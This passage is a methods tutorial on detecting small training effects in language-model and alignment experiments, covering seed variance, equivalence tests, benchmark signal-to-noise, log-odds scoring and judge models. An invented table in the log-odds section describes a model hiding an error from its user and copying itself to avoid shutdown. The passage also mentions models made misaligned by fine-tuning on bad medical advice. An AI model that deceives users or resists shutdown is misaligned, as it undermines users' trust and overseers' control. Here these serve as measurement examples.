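A paired test on a large benchmark can show that two particular models differ. But a claim that one training method works better than another is about all the models those methods could produce, and each training run produces only one of them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for treating many observations from one run as independent. For example, a million data packets from a single simulation of a computer network are one experimental unit. The same applies to a thousand answers from one trained model and to checkpoints saved during one run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats such checkpoints as repeated measurements.

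Models that differ only in their random seed can have significantly different scores. When Wang compared such pairs on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, more of them differed significantly than expected by chance. On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the best ending for a passage, fewer did. A significant difference between one DPO model and one SFT model might therefore be due only to their seeds.

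If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two methods with $k$ runs each has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$. If $s$ is 2 points, close to what Li found for DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, three runs per method can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points, five runs about 4 points and twenty runs about 1.8. With few runs, the detectable difference is more than 2.8 standard errors because $s$ must be estimated from the same runs. Adding test questions does not reduce the variation between seeds.

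The random seed can change a model's accuracy considerably while having very little effect on the behaviour that the training targeted. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or method. Detecting the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. But all three models reasoned in Greek every time. A few runs can be enough when the test measures a behaviour that training changes strongly.

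Researchers can also pair runs by seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared DPO with SFT in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model by subtracting the SFT score from the DPO score for each of five seeds. The average gain was much larger than its variation between seeds. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), by contrast, models trained on answers chosen by majority vote, and the direction of the net change differed between seeds. On the same 175 problems, the model trained with one seed learned to solve 20 and lost the ability to solve 11. The models trained with two other seeds gained 19 and 18 but lost 29 and 24. None of these three results is significant by McNemar's test, but a researcher who ran only the first seed might have reported an improvement.

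Runs can also form clusters, because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained parent are not independent. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) used a public collection of 25 separately pretrained BERT models, each fine-tuned with five seeds. It analyzed one fine-tuned model from each parent and therefore counted 25 runs instead of 125. Similarly, ten DPO runs from one SFT model show how much DPO varies, but not how much the result depends on that SFT model.

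### Correcting for many comparisons

A researcher who makes 20 independent comparisons, none of which involves a true effect, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. This is why Li did not count ORPO's p-value of 0.013 as significant. Rerunning a model until it gets a lucky score is also multiple comparison, and readers cannot correct for it if the researcher does not report the failed attempts.

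Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect. With 19 comparisons, the significance threshold rises from 1.96 to about 3.0 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.8 to about 3.85 standard errors. Regaining the original sensitivity would take almost twice as much data.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power more when researchers compare every model with every other. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models, which makes 666 pairs. Before correction, a paired comparison with a sample size of 100 could detect a difference as small as 0.28 standard deviations. The paper used the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni that relaxes the threshold after each significant result. Under the strictest Holm threshold, the smallest detectable difference was 0.48 standard deviations.

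A researcher who compares twenty methods on ten benchmarks and corrects for all 200 tests will probably find nothing significant, even if several of the methods work. An alignment experiment can avoid much of this loss of statistical power by naming one main behaviour and one main comparison in advance. The report can still include other results as exploratory findings for a later experiment to check.

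### Equivalence tests

A nonsignificant result can mean that the effect is small or that the experiment was too weak to detect it. In *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), one comparison of 172 items showed a difference of 0.009, while the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was about 0.033. The paper rightly concludes that the data could not distinguish a small effect from none.

The usual way to show that there is no important effect is to use two one-sided tests (TOST). Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, which is the smallest difference that would count as important. The researcher then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the data rule out an effect larger than the margin in either direction, at the 5% level.

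Suppose 3 points is the smallest change that matters, and two copies disagree on 10% of the items. The table shows two experiments that measured the same difference.

| Items | Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | +0.5 | 2.5 | −3.6 to +4.6 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | 1.0 | −1.1 to +2.1 | No effect as large as 3 points |

Neither difference is significant. The larger experiment rules out a harmful effect of 3 points and a helpful effect of 4 points, but the smaller one does not. Both intervals account only for variation between items, so they apply only to these two copies. Ruling out a 3-point effect of the training method in general would take about nine runs per condition if scores varied by 2 points between seeds.

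A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini on a five-point rating scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which excluded zero but was within the chosen margin of 0.25, so the models counted as equivalent. They would not have counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.2.

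Researchers must choose the equivalence margin before they see the results, because the conclusion depends heavily on it. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who already knew these results could reach either conclusion by choosing the margin to fit. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

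Equivalence tests often need more data than researchers expect. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K items. The versions disagreed on 17.7% of the items, and Singh calculated that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 items. If the true difference is zero, that sample would give about 60% power instead of the intended 80%, because the formula allows for random error in only one direction and the confidence interval can cross the margin on either side. Reaching 80% would take almost 3,800 items.

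### Positive controls

A narrow interval around zero is still misleading if the test cannot detect the behaviour. All the copies might score at the bottom of the scale, or the grader might mark every answer the same way. A positive control, which is a condition known to produce an effect, helps reveal such problems. In a study of refusal training, the control might be a copy trained on many direct examples of refusals. If its refusal score does not rise, the null result is only weak evidence that the method under study has no effect.

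*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used the same logic in an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. One system passed and a weaker one failed on the same 635 items, which shows that the test does not pass every system.

In an analysis of safety testing, Kaur explains why a test needs a known-safe model as a control as well as a known-unsafe one. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur notes that developers often build unsafe reference models but rarely report how often their tests detect them.

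To show that a test is sensitive to weak effects, the researcher needs a control whose effect is about the size that matters, and a calculation of the minimum detectable effect. A strong control is not enough, because a test that detects a 50-point change in refusals could easily miss a 3-point change.

### A series of training doses

Models trained with different doses of the same training can serve as controls. The dose can be the number of examples, the number of passes through the data or the share of examples that show the desired behaviour. If a behaviour changes steadily as the dose increases, random variation becomes a less likely explanation. If the behaviour doesn't change even at a dose well above the one under study, but a positive control does change it, the evidence for a negligible effect is much stronger than a single comparison could provide.

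In their experiment on political values, Liu and colleagues trained models on eleven mixtures of survey answers and later repeated the main experiment to get three seeds per mixture. The typical standard deviation of their agreement score between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence of training methods. That is small compared with the shift they saw as the mixture changed, from almost no Democratic answers to almost all Democratic answers.

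If the effect grows linearly with dose, spreading runs over many doses makes the estimate of the total change less precise. With 33 runs over eleven evenly spaced doses, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.55 times the standard deviation between runs. Splitting the same runs between the lowest and highest doses would reduce this to about 0.35. Intermediate doses are useful when the response may not be linear, and there is good reason to expect this in preference training. One of Najafi and Fyshe's DPO models lost most of its early gain between the first and fifth passes through the data, so comparing no training with five passes would have shown little effect.

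## Benchmarks and scores that carry more signal

More test questions and more training runs reduce random variation, but both take extra compute. Switching benchmarks, or scoring the same one differently, can sometimes make an experiment much more sensitive with almost no extra compute.

### Signal, noise and decision accuracy

Developers often compare training methods on small models and use the winner for a large one. Heineman and colleagues studied which benchmarks make this reliable. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of comparable models, divided by the group's average score:

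$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar m}$$

Noise is the variation in a single model's score near the end of training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and the score moves up and down from one checkpoint to the next. If the scores of the last few checkpoints have a standard deviation of $s$ and an average of $\bar c$, then

$$\text{noise} = \frac{s}{\bar c}$$

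The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise. Suppose 25 models score between 30% and 36%, with an average of 33%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across checkpoints. The signal is 6/33, or 0.18, the noise is 0.5/33, or 0.015, and the ratio is 12. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the ratio would be 2, and most models' rankings would depend on exactly when training stopped.

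Measuring noise between checkpoints requires no extra training runs. To test whether this noise can stand in for other kinds, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed in their random starting parameters and ten that differed in the order of their training data. Benchmarks that were noisier between checkpoints were also noisier across both sets of models ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86).

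Decision accuracy measures how well results on small models predict the ranking of training methods on large ones. It is the share of pairs of methods that rank in the same order at both sizes.

The full study covered 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and 465 models (375 according to the abstract) with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. The main experiment used models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how 25 collections of pretraining text would rank at 1 billion parameters. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.791, accounting for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks.

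Signal and noise both matter. MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, had almost equal signal (0.054 and 0.056), but CommonsenseQA had more than twice the noise. Scores from the smaller models predicted the order of about 89% of pairs of 1-billion-parameter models on MMLU and 69% on CommonsenseQA.

The ratio is only a rough guide. SQuAD, a reading test, had one of the highest ratios, but its decision accuracy was only about 60%. The definition of signal also depends entirely on the two most extreme models, so one broken model can make a benchmark look informative. Heineman and colleagues chose this definition from about twenty because it correlated best with decision accuracy, so the reported correlation may be slightly too high. The choice probably matters little, since the standard deviation divided by the average correlated almost as well.

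The ratio also changes with model size. On HellaSwag, it fell from 39.8 for models of about 1.5 billion parameters to 8.2 at 32 billion. On a 500-problem version of MATH, it rose from 0.9 at about 1.5 billion to 4.5 at 7 billion. A benchmark that works well for large models may be useless for small ones, and the reverse can also happen.

Heineman and colleagues studied pretraining and capability, not alignment. They did not test whether a high signal-to-noise ratio helps to detect the effects of DPO, or whether small models' safety scores predict those of larger models. They measured noise as the variation between a run's last few checkpoints, which may not work for DPO because the runs are short and the model may still be learning at those checkpoints. In an alignment experiment, the variation between training seeds is a safer measure of noise.

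### Better subsets and averaged checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues tried three ways to raise the ratio. The simplest is to drop the parts of a benchmark that separate models poorly. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, using only six topics beat using the full set by 5 points.

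Faulty questions explain part of this. Half of the 20 most error-prone MMLU subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Adding questions of the same quality helped up to about 1,000 questions, but some benchmarks improved little beyond that. A random 1,000 questions from ARC-Easy gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as long.

An alignment researcher could select the parts of a safety test in the same way, but must use models that aren't in the experiment. Otherwise the selection will favour questions on which the trained copy happened to do well.

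Averaging a model's score over its last five checkpoints reduces noise. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both small and large models, decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Accuracy changed by less than a point on most individual benchmarks and fell slightly on a few. Averaging helped more when they used small models to predict the exact score of a 13-billion-parameter model. The error on GSM8K, for example, fell from 7.5 points to 3.9.

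### Bits per byte

The largest gains came from changing the score. Bits per byte measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{\log_2 \pi(y^*\mid x)}{\text{number of bytes in } y^*}$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer to question $x$, and a lower score is better. If a model gives a ten-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, the score is 1.0. If training raises the probability to 1 in 256, the score improves to 0.8. An exact-match test would probably miss this improvement, because the model would still answer wrongly more than 99% of the time.

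The table compares bits per byte with each benchmark's usual score. Decision accuracy here is how well results from 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking at 1 billion parameters. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
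|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Switching to bits per byte helped most on benchmarks where small models could solve hardly any problems. Ranking the small models by their MATH scores was no better than chance, while ranking them by bits per byte ordered nine in ten pairs correctly. On ARC-Easy, which small models can already do, the signal-to-noise ratio tripled but decision accuracy stayed the same. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of all the benchmarks.

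These figures don't show whether bits per byte measures what a developer cares about. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same score at both sizes. The 90% for MATH means that models with better bits per byte at the small size usually had better bits per byte at the large size. It doesn't show that the large models solved more problems.

### Screening tests in advance

Hugging Face faced a similar problem in 2024 while preparing training text in many languages. It needed tests that could compare small models early in training, but many of the available ones were poor translations or far too hard. *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes how the company's researchers tried 185 tests in nine languages. They trained 49 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, most of them on 30 billion tokens, and checked each test for four properties.

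| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| Scores improve during training | Rank correlation between training step and score, at least 0.5 on average |
| Scores vary little between seeds | Average score divided by the standard deviation between seeds, above 20 |
| Models can beat chance | Best model's score minus the score from guessing |
| The ranking of models is stable | Agreement between rankings at consecutive checkpoints, after 15 billion tokens |

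*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a large multilingual dataset, also chose its tests by measurable criteria. It kept 96 tests, called FineTasks. It relaxed the noise requirement for tests with free-form answers, which are noisier but can reveal problems such as a model replying in the wrong language.

Hugging Face's signal-to-noise ratio uses the average score instead of the gap between models, which Heineman and colleagues use. If every model guesses on a four-option test, with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ratio is 50 even though the test cannot distinguish between them. The other three requirements are meant to exclude such tests.

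A test's reliability can depend on details that are hard to predict. XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, met the requirements in six languages but failed in Chinese. Of the four Chinese versions the researchers tried, only the one written by native speakers was reliable. This is a reason to pilot even a well-known test.

An alignment experiment could track scores against the training dose instead of the training step. A useful test would give scores that change steadily as the dose increases, vary little between seeds and stay well above the floor. The pilot would also need a positive control, because otherwise the researcher could reject a good test when the training had no effect.

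### Adaptive item selection

Another way to get more from a benchmark is to give each model questions that suit its ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted a method from computerised school exams. They first used the results of 102 models to fit an item response curve to every question in six benchmarks. Then, for a new model:

1. The program starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, $\theta$.
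2. It picks the unused question with the most information at that ability, $I = a^2p(1-p)$, where $a$ is the question's discrimination and $p$ is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly.
3. It updates the ability estimate using the answer.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has asked a fixed number of questions, or until the estimate is precise enough.

A question gives the most information when $p$, the model's probability of answering it correctly, is one half, so a weak model gets easy questions and a strong model gets hard ones. The final score is the ability estimate, which accounts for the difficulty of the questions as well as the number of correct answers.

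Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints of six models, most with about 7 billion parameters and the smallest with 2.8 billion. The table compares the method with accuracy on randomly chosen questions, using two measures for which lower is better. Variation is how much the score jumps between checkpoints, relative to the total improvement during training. Rank error is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another benchmark of the same ability.

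| Questions per benchmark | Variation, random | Variation, adaptive | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 6.1 | 16.9 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptive questions produced less variation and lower rank error than 500 random ones. On MMLU, the adaptive test beat random selection with one-fiftieth as many questions. Most of the reduction in variation came from the choice of questions, while most of the reduction in rank error came from scoring by ability. The method also avoids faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

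In alignment experiments, the untrained and trained copies may get different questions, which rules out a question-by-question comparison such as McNemar's test. The fitted curves also come from models without chat training. If alignment training makes some kinds of question easier and others harder, a single ability estimate will hide this. The curves that Hofmann and colleagues used also have no guessing rate, so the ability estimate may be wrong for a small model that gets hard questions right by luck. One compromise is to use the fitted curves to choose a single set of questions suited to the untrained copy, then give that set to both.

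*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the adaptive method to six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts, rankings of ten new models based on six adaptive prompts had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those from the full test, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. But on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, random prompts did just as well as adaptive ones, and on the multiple-choice SafetyBench, random prompts did better once the test was long enough.

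Ability estimates can spread out models that crowd near the top of a scale. On Anthropic's red-team prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this spread comes only from the change of scale. With 1,000 prompts, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 unsafe replies and 1, a difference that an ordinary statistical test would easily detect. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests for harmful help and still be easy to trick.

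Ranking ten different models is easier than detecting a small change in one. Six prompts may be enough to show that one developer's model is much safer than another's, but they could not measure a shift of a few points after DPO.

### Log-odds of the aligned answer

In an alignment experiment, the counterpart of bits per byte is the probability of an aligned answer. The probabilities of aligned and misaligned answers can rise together, though, so a better score compares the two. The log-odds do this:

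$$\ell = \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{aligned}}\mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{misaligned}}\mid x)}$$

If both probabilities double, $\ell$ stays the same. A value of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a positive value means the model favours the aligned one.

The table shows two invented questions, each with two options. The model chooses the misaligned option on both questions before and after training, so it scores zero both times on a test that records only the most probable option.

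| Question | Aligned option before | Aligned option after | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to hide an error from the user | 10% | 40% | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Whether to copy itself to avoid shutdown | 0.1% | 0.6% | −6.9 | −5.1 |

The log-odds of the aligned option rise by 1.8 on both questions, so its odds grow sixfold. A model that samples its answers would admit the error four times in ten instead of one time in ten. The same increase would barely change what the model does on the question about shutdown.

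Log-odds can also reveal an effect on a small test that counting the model's choices would miss. Suppose training raises the log-odds of the aligned option by 0.3 on average over 100 questions, and the change has a standard deviation of 1 between questions. The standard error is 0.1, so the average change is three standard errors from zero. If only three of the model's choices on the same questions switched to the aligned option and none switched back, McNemar's test on those choices would show no significant difference.

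When calculating the log-odds, researchers should present each question with its options in both orders. A difference in length between the two answers can distort the level of the log-odds, but it matters less for the change between the two copies of the model, since both are scored on the same answers. Researchers should also report the total probability of the two options. If that total is only 1%, the model would nearly always write something else, so the log-odds are weak evidence of its behaviour.

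### Classifier scores over many samples

Free-form text has no fixed options to compare, so a researcher can collect many samples, have a classifier estimate the probability that each one is harmful, and average these probabilities. The average can show a drop from 30% to 20% even if the classifier would label every sample harmless.

An early experiment used such scores to find large effects in very small models. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text. In their most successful method, an automatic scorer rated each sentence, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learned from the bad text but associated it with the "bad" marker. To get acceptable text, the researchers began each sample with the "good" marker.

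The Detoxify classifier scored 4,096 short samples from each model for toxicity, meaning insults, threats and similar language. The average score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the markers, a 13-fold reduction. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, 100 samples from the ordinary model would contain only one or two toxic texts on average, too few to show an improvement reliably. In 4,096 samples, the expected numbers would be about 58 for the ordinary model and 5 for the model trained with the markers.

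The main weakness of the toxicity result is that the same classifier labelled the training text and graded the models' output, so the models could have learned its mistakes. An independent classifier or a sample of human ratings would have made the result stronger. This is less of a concern for the task of writing Python code that follows a style guide, because a program can check most of the rules exactly. Korbak and colleagues also measured how closely the models' text resembled GPT-3's, which would reveal a model that had lowered its toxicity by writing repetitive nonsense.

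### Changes inside the model

Training can also change a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. An exploratory experiment with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters suggests that these changes can be detected well before any change in behaviour. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the models on medical advice, of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. Earlier research had shown that training on bad medical advice can make a model misbehave on other subjects.

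The researcher gave every copy the same prompts and measured how far its activations at one layer had moved from those of a copy trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations moved 28% as far as with 100%, and with 10%, they moved 45% as far. The models then answered about 400 open-ended questions, and judge models flagged a meaningful share of the answers only at 100% bad advice. After an automated search for more revealing prompts, the behavioural tests began to detect misalignment at 50% bad advice.

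The comparison probably exaggerates how early activations reveal misalignment. A distance can never be negative, so any difference in training data or seed will produce some movement. The published results don't include the distance between two copies trained only on good advice, which would show how much of the 28% to expect without bad advice. The movement might also reflect what the model learned about medicine, without affecting its behaviour elsewhere. The behavioural tests were too small to rule out rare failures. Even zero failures in 400 answers is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.75%.

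*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) also found internal differences between models whose chat scores differed little. The researchers trained three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six alignment methods, including PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning. A judge model marked their answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

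| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |

Apart from ORPO's collapse on two of the models, no method moved the average by more than 0.3 points. Differences this small could easily be noise, since each average comes from only about 80 marked turns. The gap between the highest and lowest scores can also be a misleading measure of signal, because a single outlier can inflate it. The seven Llama scores span 4.5 points, but only 0.4 without ORPO.

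Sinha and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' activations to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made this easier, PPO and SimPO changed it little, and DPO and ORPO made it harder in Llama and Qwen. DPO therefore changed how Qwen represents preferences internally, while Qwen's chat score rose by only 0.04.

It is unclear what this means for behaviour. A probe can find information that the model does not use, so a less accurate probe does not necessarily mean a worse model. The effects also differed between model families, and all three models had already gone through instruction training, which may have left little room for better chat scores. The safest conclusion is that similar chat scores do not show that two methods changed a model in the same way.

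### Whether a sensitive score matters

A sensitive score can detect changes that have no practical consequence. The clearest example is the margin in the DPO loss, which is the rise in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one since training began. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that the loss always pushes these log-odds upward. A wider margin on the training pairs therefore shows that training reduced the loss, which is weak evidence of better answers.

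*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that DPO steadily widened the margins in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. But when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. In another experiment, judges compared the model's own answers with a baseline. Its win rate and the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while the share of correct rankings kept rising. These results are consistent with other evidence that validation loss is a poor guide to DPO settings.

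The size of a margin is also hard to interpret. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), one variant of DPO picked the preferred answer in unseen pairs about 8 percentage points more often than the next-best method, but its margins were not proportional to the differences in quality between the answers. Another variant's margins tracked those differences better, even though it picked the preferred answer less often.

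Log-odds on two-option questions are less vulnerable to this objection, because the same probabilities determine which option the model picks. With a preference pair, the model may be very unlikely to write either of the two long answers, so their relative probability can change a great deal without affecting the answers it does write. Still, a model's choice between two printed options may not match what it does in a conversation, and a large change in log-odds can be negligible in practice, as in the invented shutdown question.

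### Validating a sensitive score

To answer the objection, researchers need to show that changes in the sensitive score predict changes in behaviour. They could train copies of the model with different amounts of alignment training, using several seeds for each amount, and train control copies on the same amounts of neutral text. The score should barely change in the controls. Researchers should also compute it on prompts and answers that were not used in training, with a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward.

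The researchers would then predict each copy's behaviour from its score and check the prediction against many free-form answers to new prompts. In the medical-advice experiment, they would need many more answers from the 5% copy. If its true rate of misaligned answers had risen from 0.1% to 1%, about 1,050 answers from each copy would usually reveal the change. If several thousand answers showed no increase, the movement in activations would look more like a harmless side effect. It could still be an early warning if copies with more movement misbehaved sooner when training continued.

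Researchers can also intervene directly on activations. Dombrowski and colleagues' refusal ablation is a good example to follow, because removing a single internal direction changed how the models behaved. Passing such a test shows that an internal change matters to behaviour.

In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) weighted each benchmark question so that the total score would rank models by an outside standard, helpfulness. They learned the weights from small and medium-sized models, then tested the weighted score on unseen models with at least 70 billion parameters. It ordered 77.8% of model pairs correctly, compared with 54.2% for the unweighted benchmarks.

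The result depended, however, on which reward model supplied the helpfulness rankings. With a different reward model, the weighted score ordered only 62.0% of pairs correctly, no better than the best single task. Learning the weights also took around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, far more than most alignment experiments have. A small experiment can more easily check one score, chosen in advance, against human ratings of a few hundred answers.

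## Comparing free answers with a judge model

Alignment training often changes qualities that an answer key can't measure, such as how clear or considerate a reply is. To measure these changes, researchers use a judge model to compare two models' answers to the same prompts. This can reveal improvements in models too weak for most exams, but the result depends on the judge.

### From verdicts to Elo scores

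The judge reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer or scores both. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, describe an open-source tool in which the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. The tool converts the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ into a probability that A is better:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Scores of 10 and 1 give A a 94% chance of winning, scores of 10 and 9 give it 57%, and equal scores give it 50%. A model's win rate is its average chance of winning over all prompts.

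Elo scores combine results against several opponents. Each model gets a rating $R$, and the ratings predict the win rates:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Software finds the ratings that best fit all the verdicts. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate, and a 200-point lead to 76%. Only differences between ratings matter, so researchers fix one model's rating at an arbitrary value such as 1,000.

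Lushtaku and colleagues found that ratings based on their judge differed from ratings based on human votes by an average of 54 points per model. Two copies of one model may share much of that error, which would make it matter less when measuring an alignment effect than when ranking unrelated models.

### Why the opponent matters

An exact-match test gives two wrong answers the same score, but a judge model can still prefer the one that sets up the problem correctly and makes a mistake only in the last step. An unbiased judge gives two equally good versions of a model a 50% win rate each, however hard the prompts are, so even a very weak model's win rate can rise or fall. This helps explain how DPO could raise OLMo-1B's win rate on AlpacaEval by nine points without changing its GSM8K score.

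If the opponent is much stronger, the small model's win rate is again close to zero. Lushtaku and colleagues compared EuroLLM-1.7B with the fixed opponents used in several benchmarks. The model won about 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and almost none on the harder Arena-Hard v2.0. Small improvements are hard to detect at such low win rates. A model rated 600 points below its opponent wins about 3% of the time, and if training adds 50 points, its win rate rises by only one percentage point. Against an equal opponent, the same gain would raise it by seven. Detecting the gain therefore takes about six times as many comparisons against the stronger opponent as against an equal one.

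Judges can also undervalue a weak model's correct answers. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined mathematics problems that one model had solved and another had not. Judges were more likely to identify the correct answer when it came from the stronger model.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as the common opponent. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank them. They recommend using a natural baseline where one exists, which in an alignment experiment is the untrained copy. They calculate that detecting a true win rate of 55%, or an advantage of about 35 Elo points, takes 617 comparisons with a clear winner, even when testing only for improvement.

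### Preference training across five model sizes

Mahadik and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how well judges work across model sizes. They trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, first with SFT on about 1.9 million examples and then with DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs. They varied $\beta$ and the DPO learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and tested nine of the combinations at every model size.

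The evaluation used eleven benchmarks. Four were chat tests graded by a judge model: Elo, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. The other seven, including GSM8K and GPQA, were static tests with fixed scoring rules. Two judge models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, separately graded the same chat answers.

At 4 billion parameters, the 176-point Elo gain from DPO corresponds to a win rate of about 73% against the SFT model, and the 295-point gap between the best and worst settings corresponds to a win rate of 84.5%. The Elo scores were not corrected for answer length, so some of the gain could come from longer answers.

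The table shows rank correlations between orderings of the settings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The first two columns are averages over pairs of tests, with Qwen as the judge for the chat tests. The last column compares the two judges' overall chat rankings of the nine shared settings.

| Model size | Between chat tests | Between static tests | Between judges |
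|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

The chat tests agreed with each other far more than the static tests did. This is partly expected, because the static tests measure different abilities and the chat tests share a judge. The best settings also differed between the two groups. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for the static tests was five times the best rate for the chat tests.

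Even the chat tests sometimes disagreed with each other. In a further experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaging the four tests would have hidden the disagreement. Three of them ranked the settings similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95, but AlpacaEval correlated negatively with all three.

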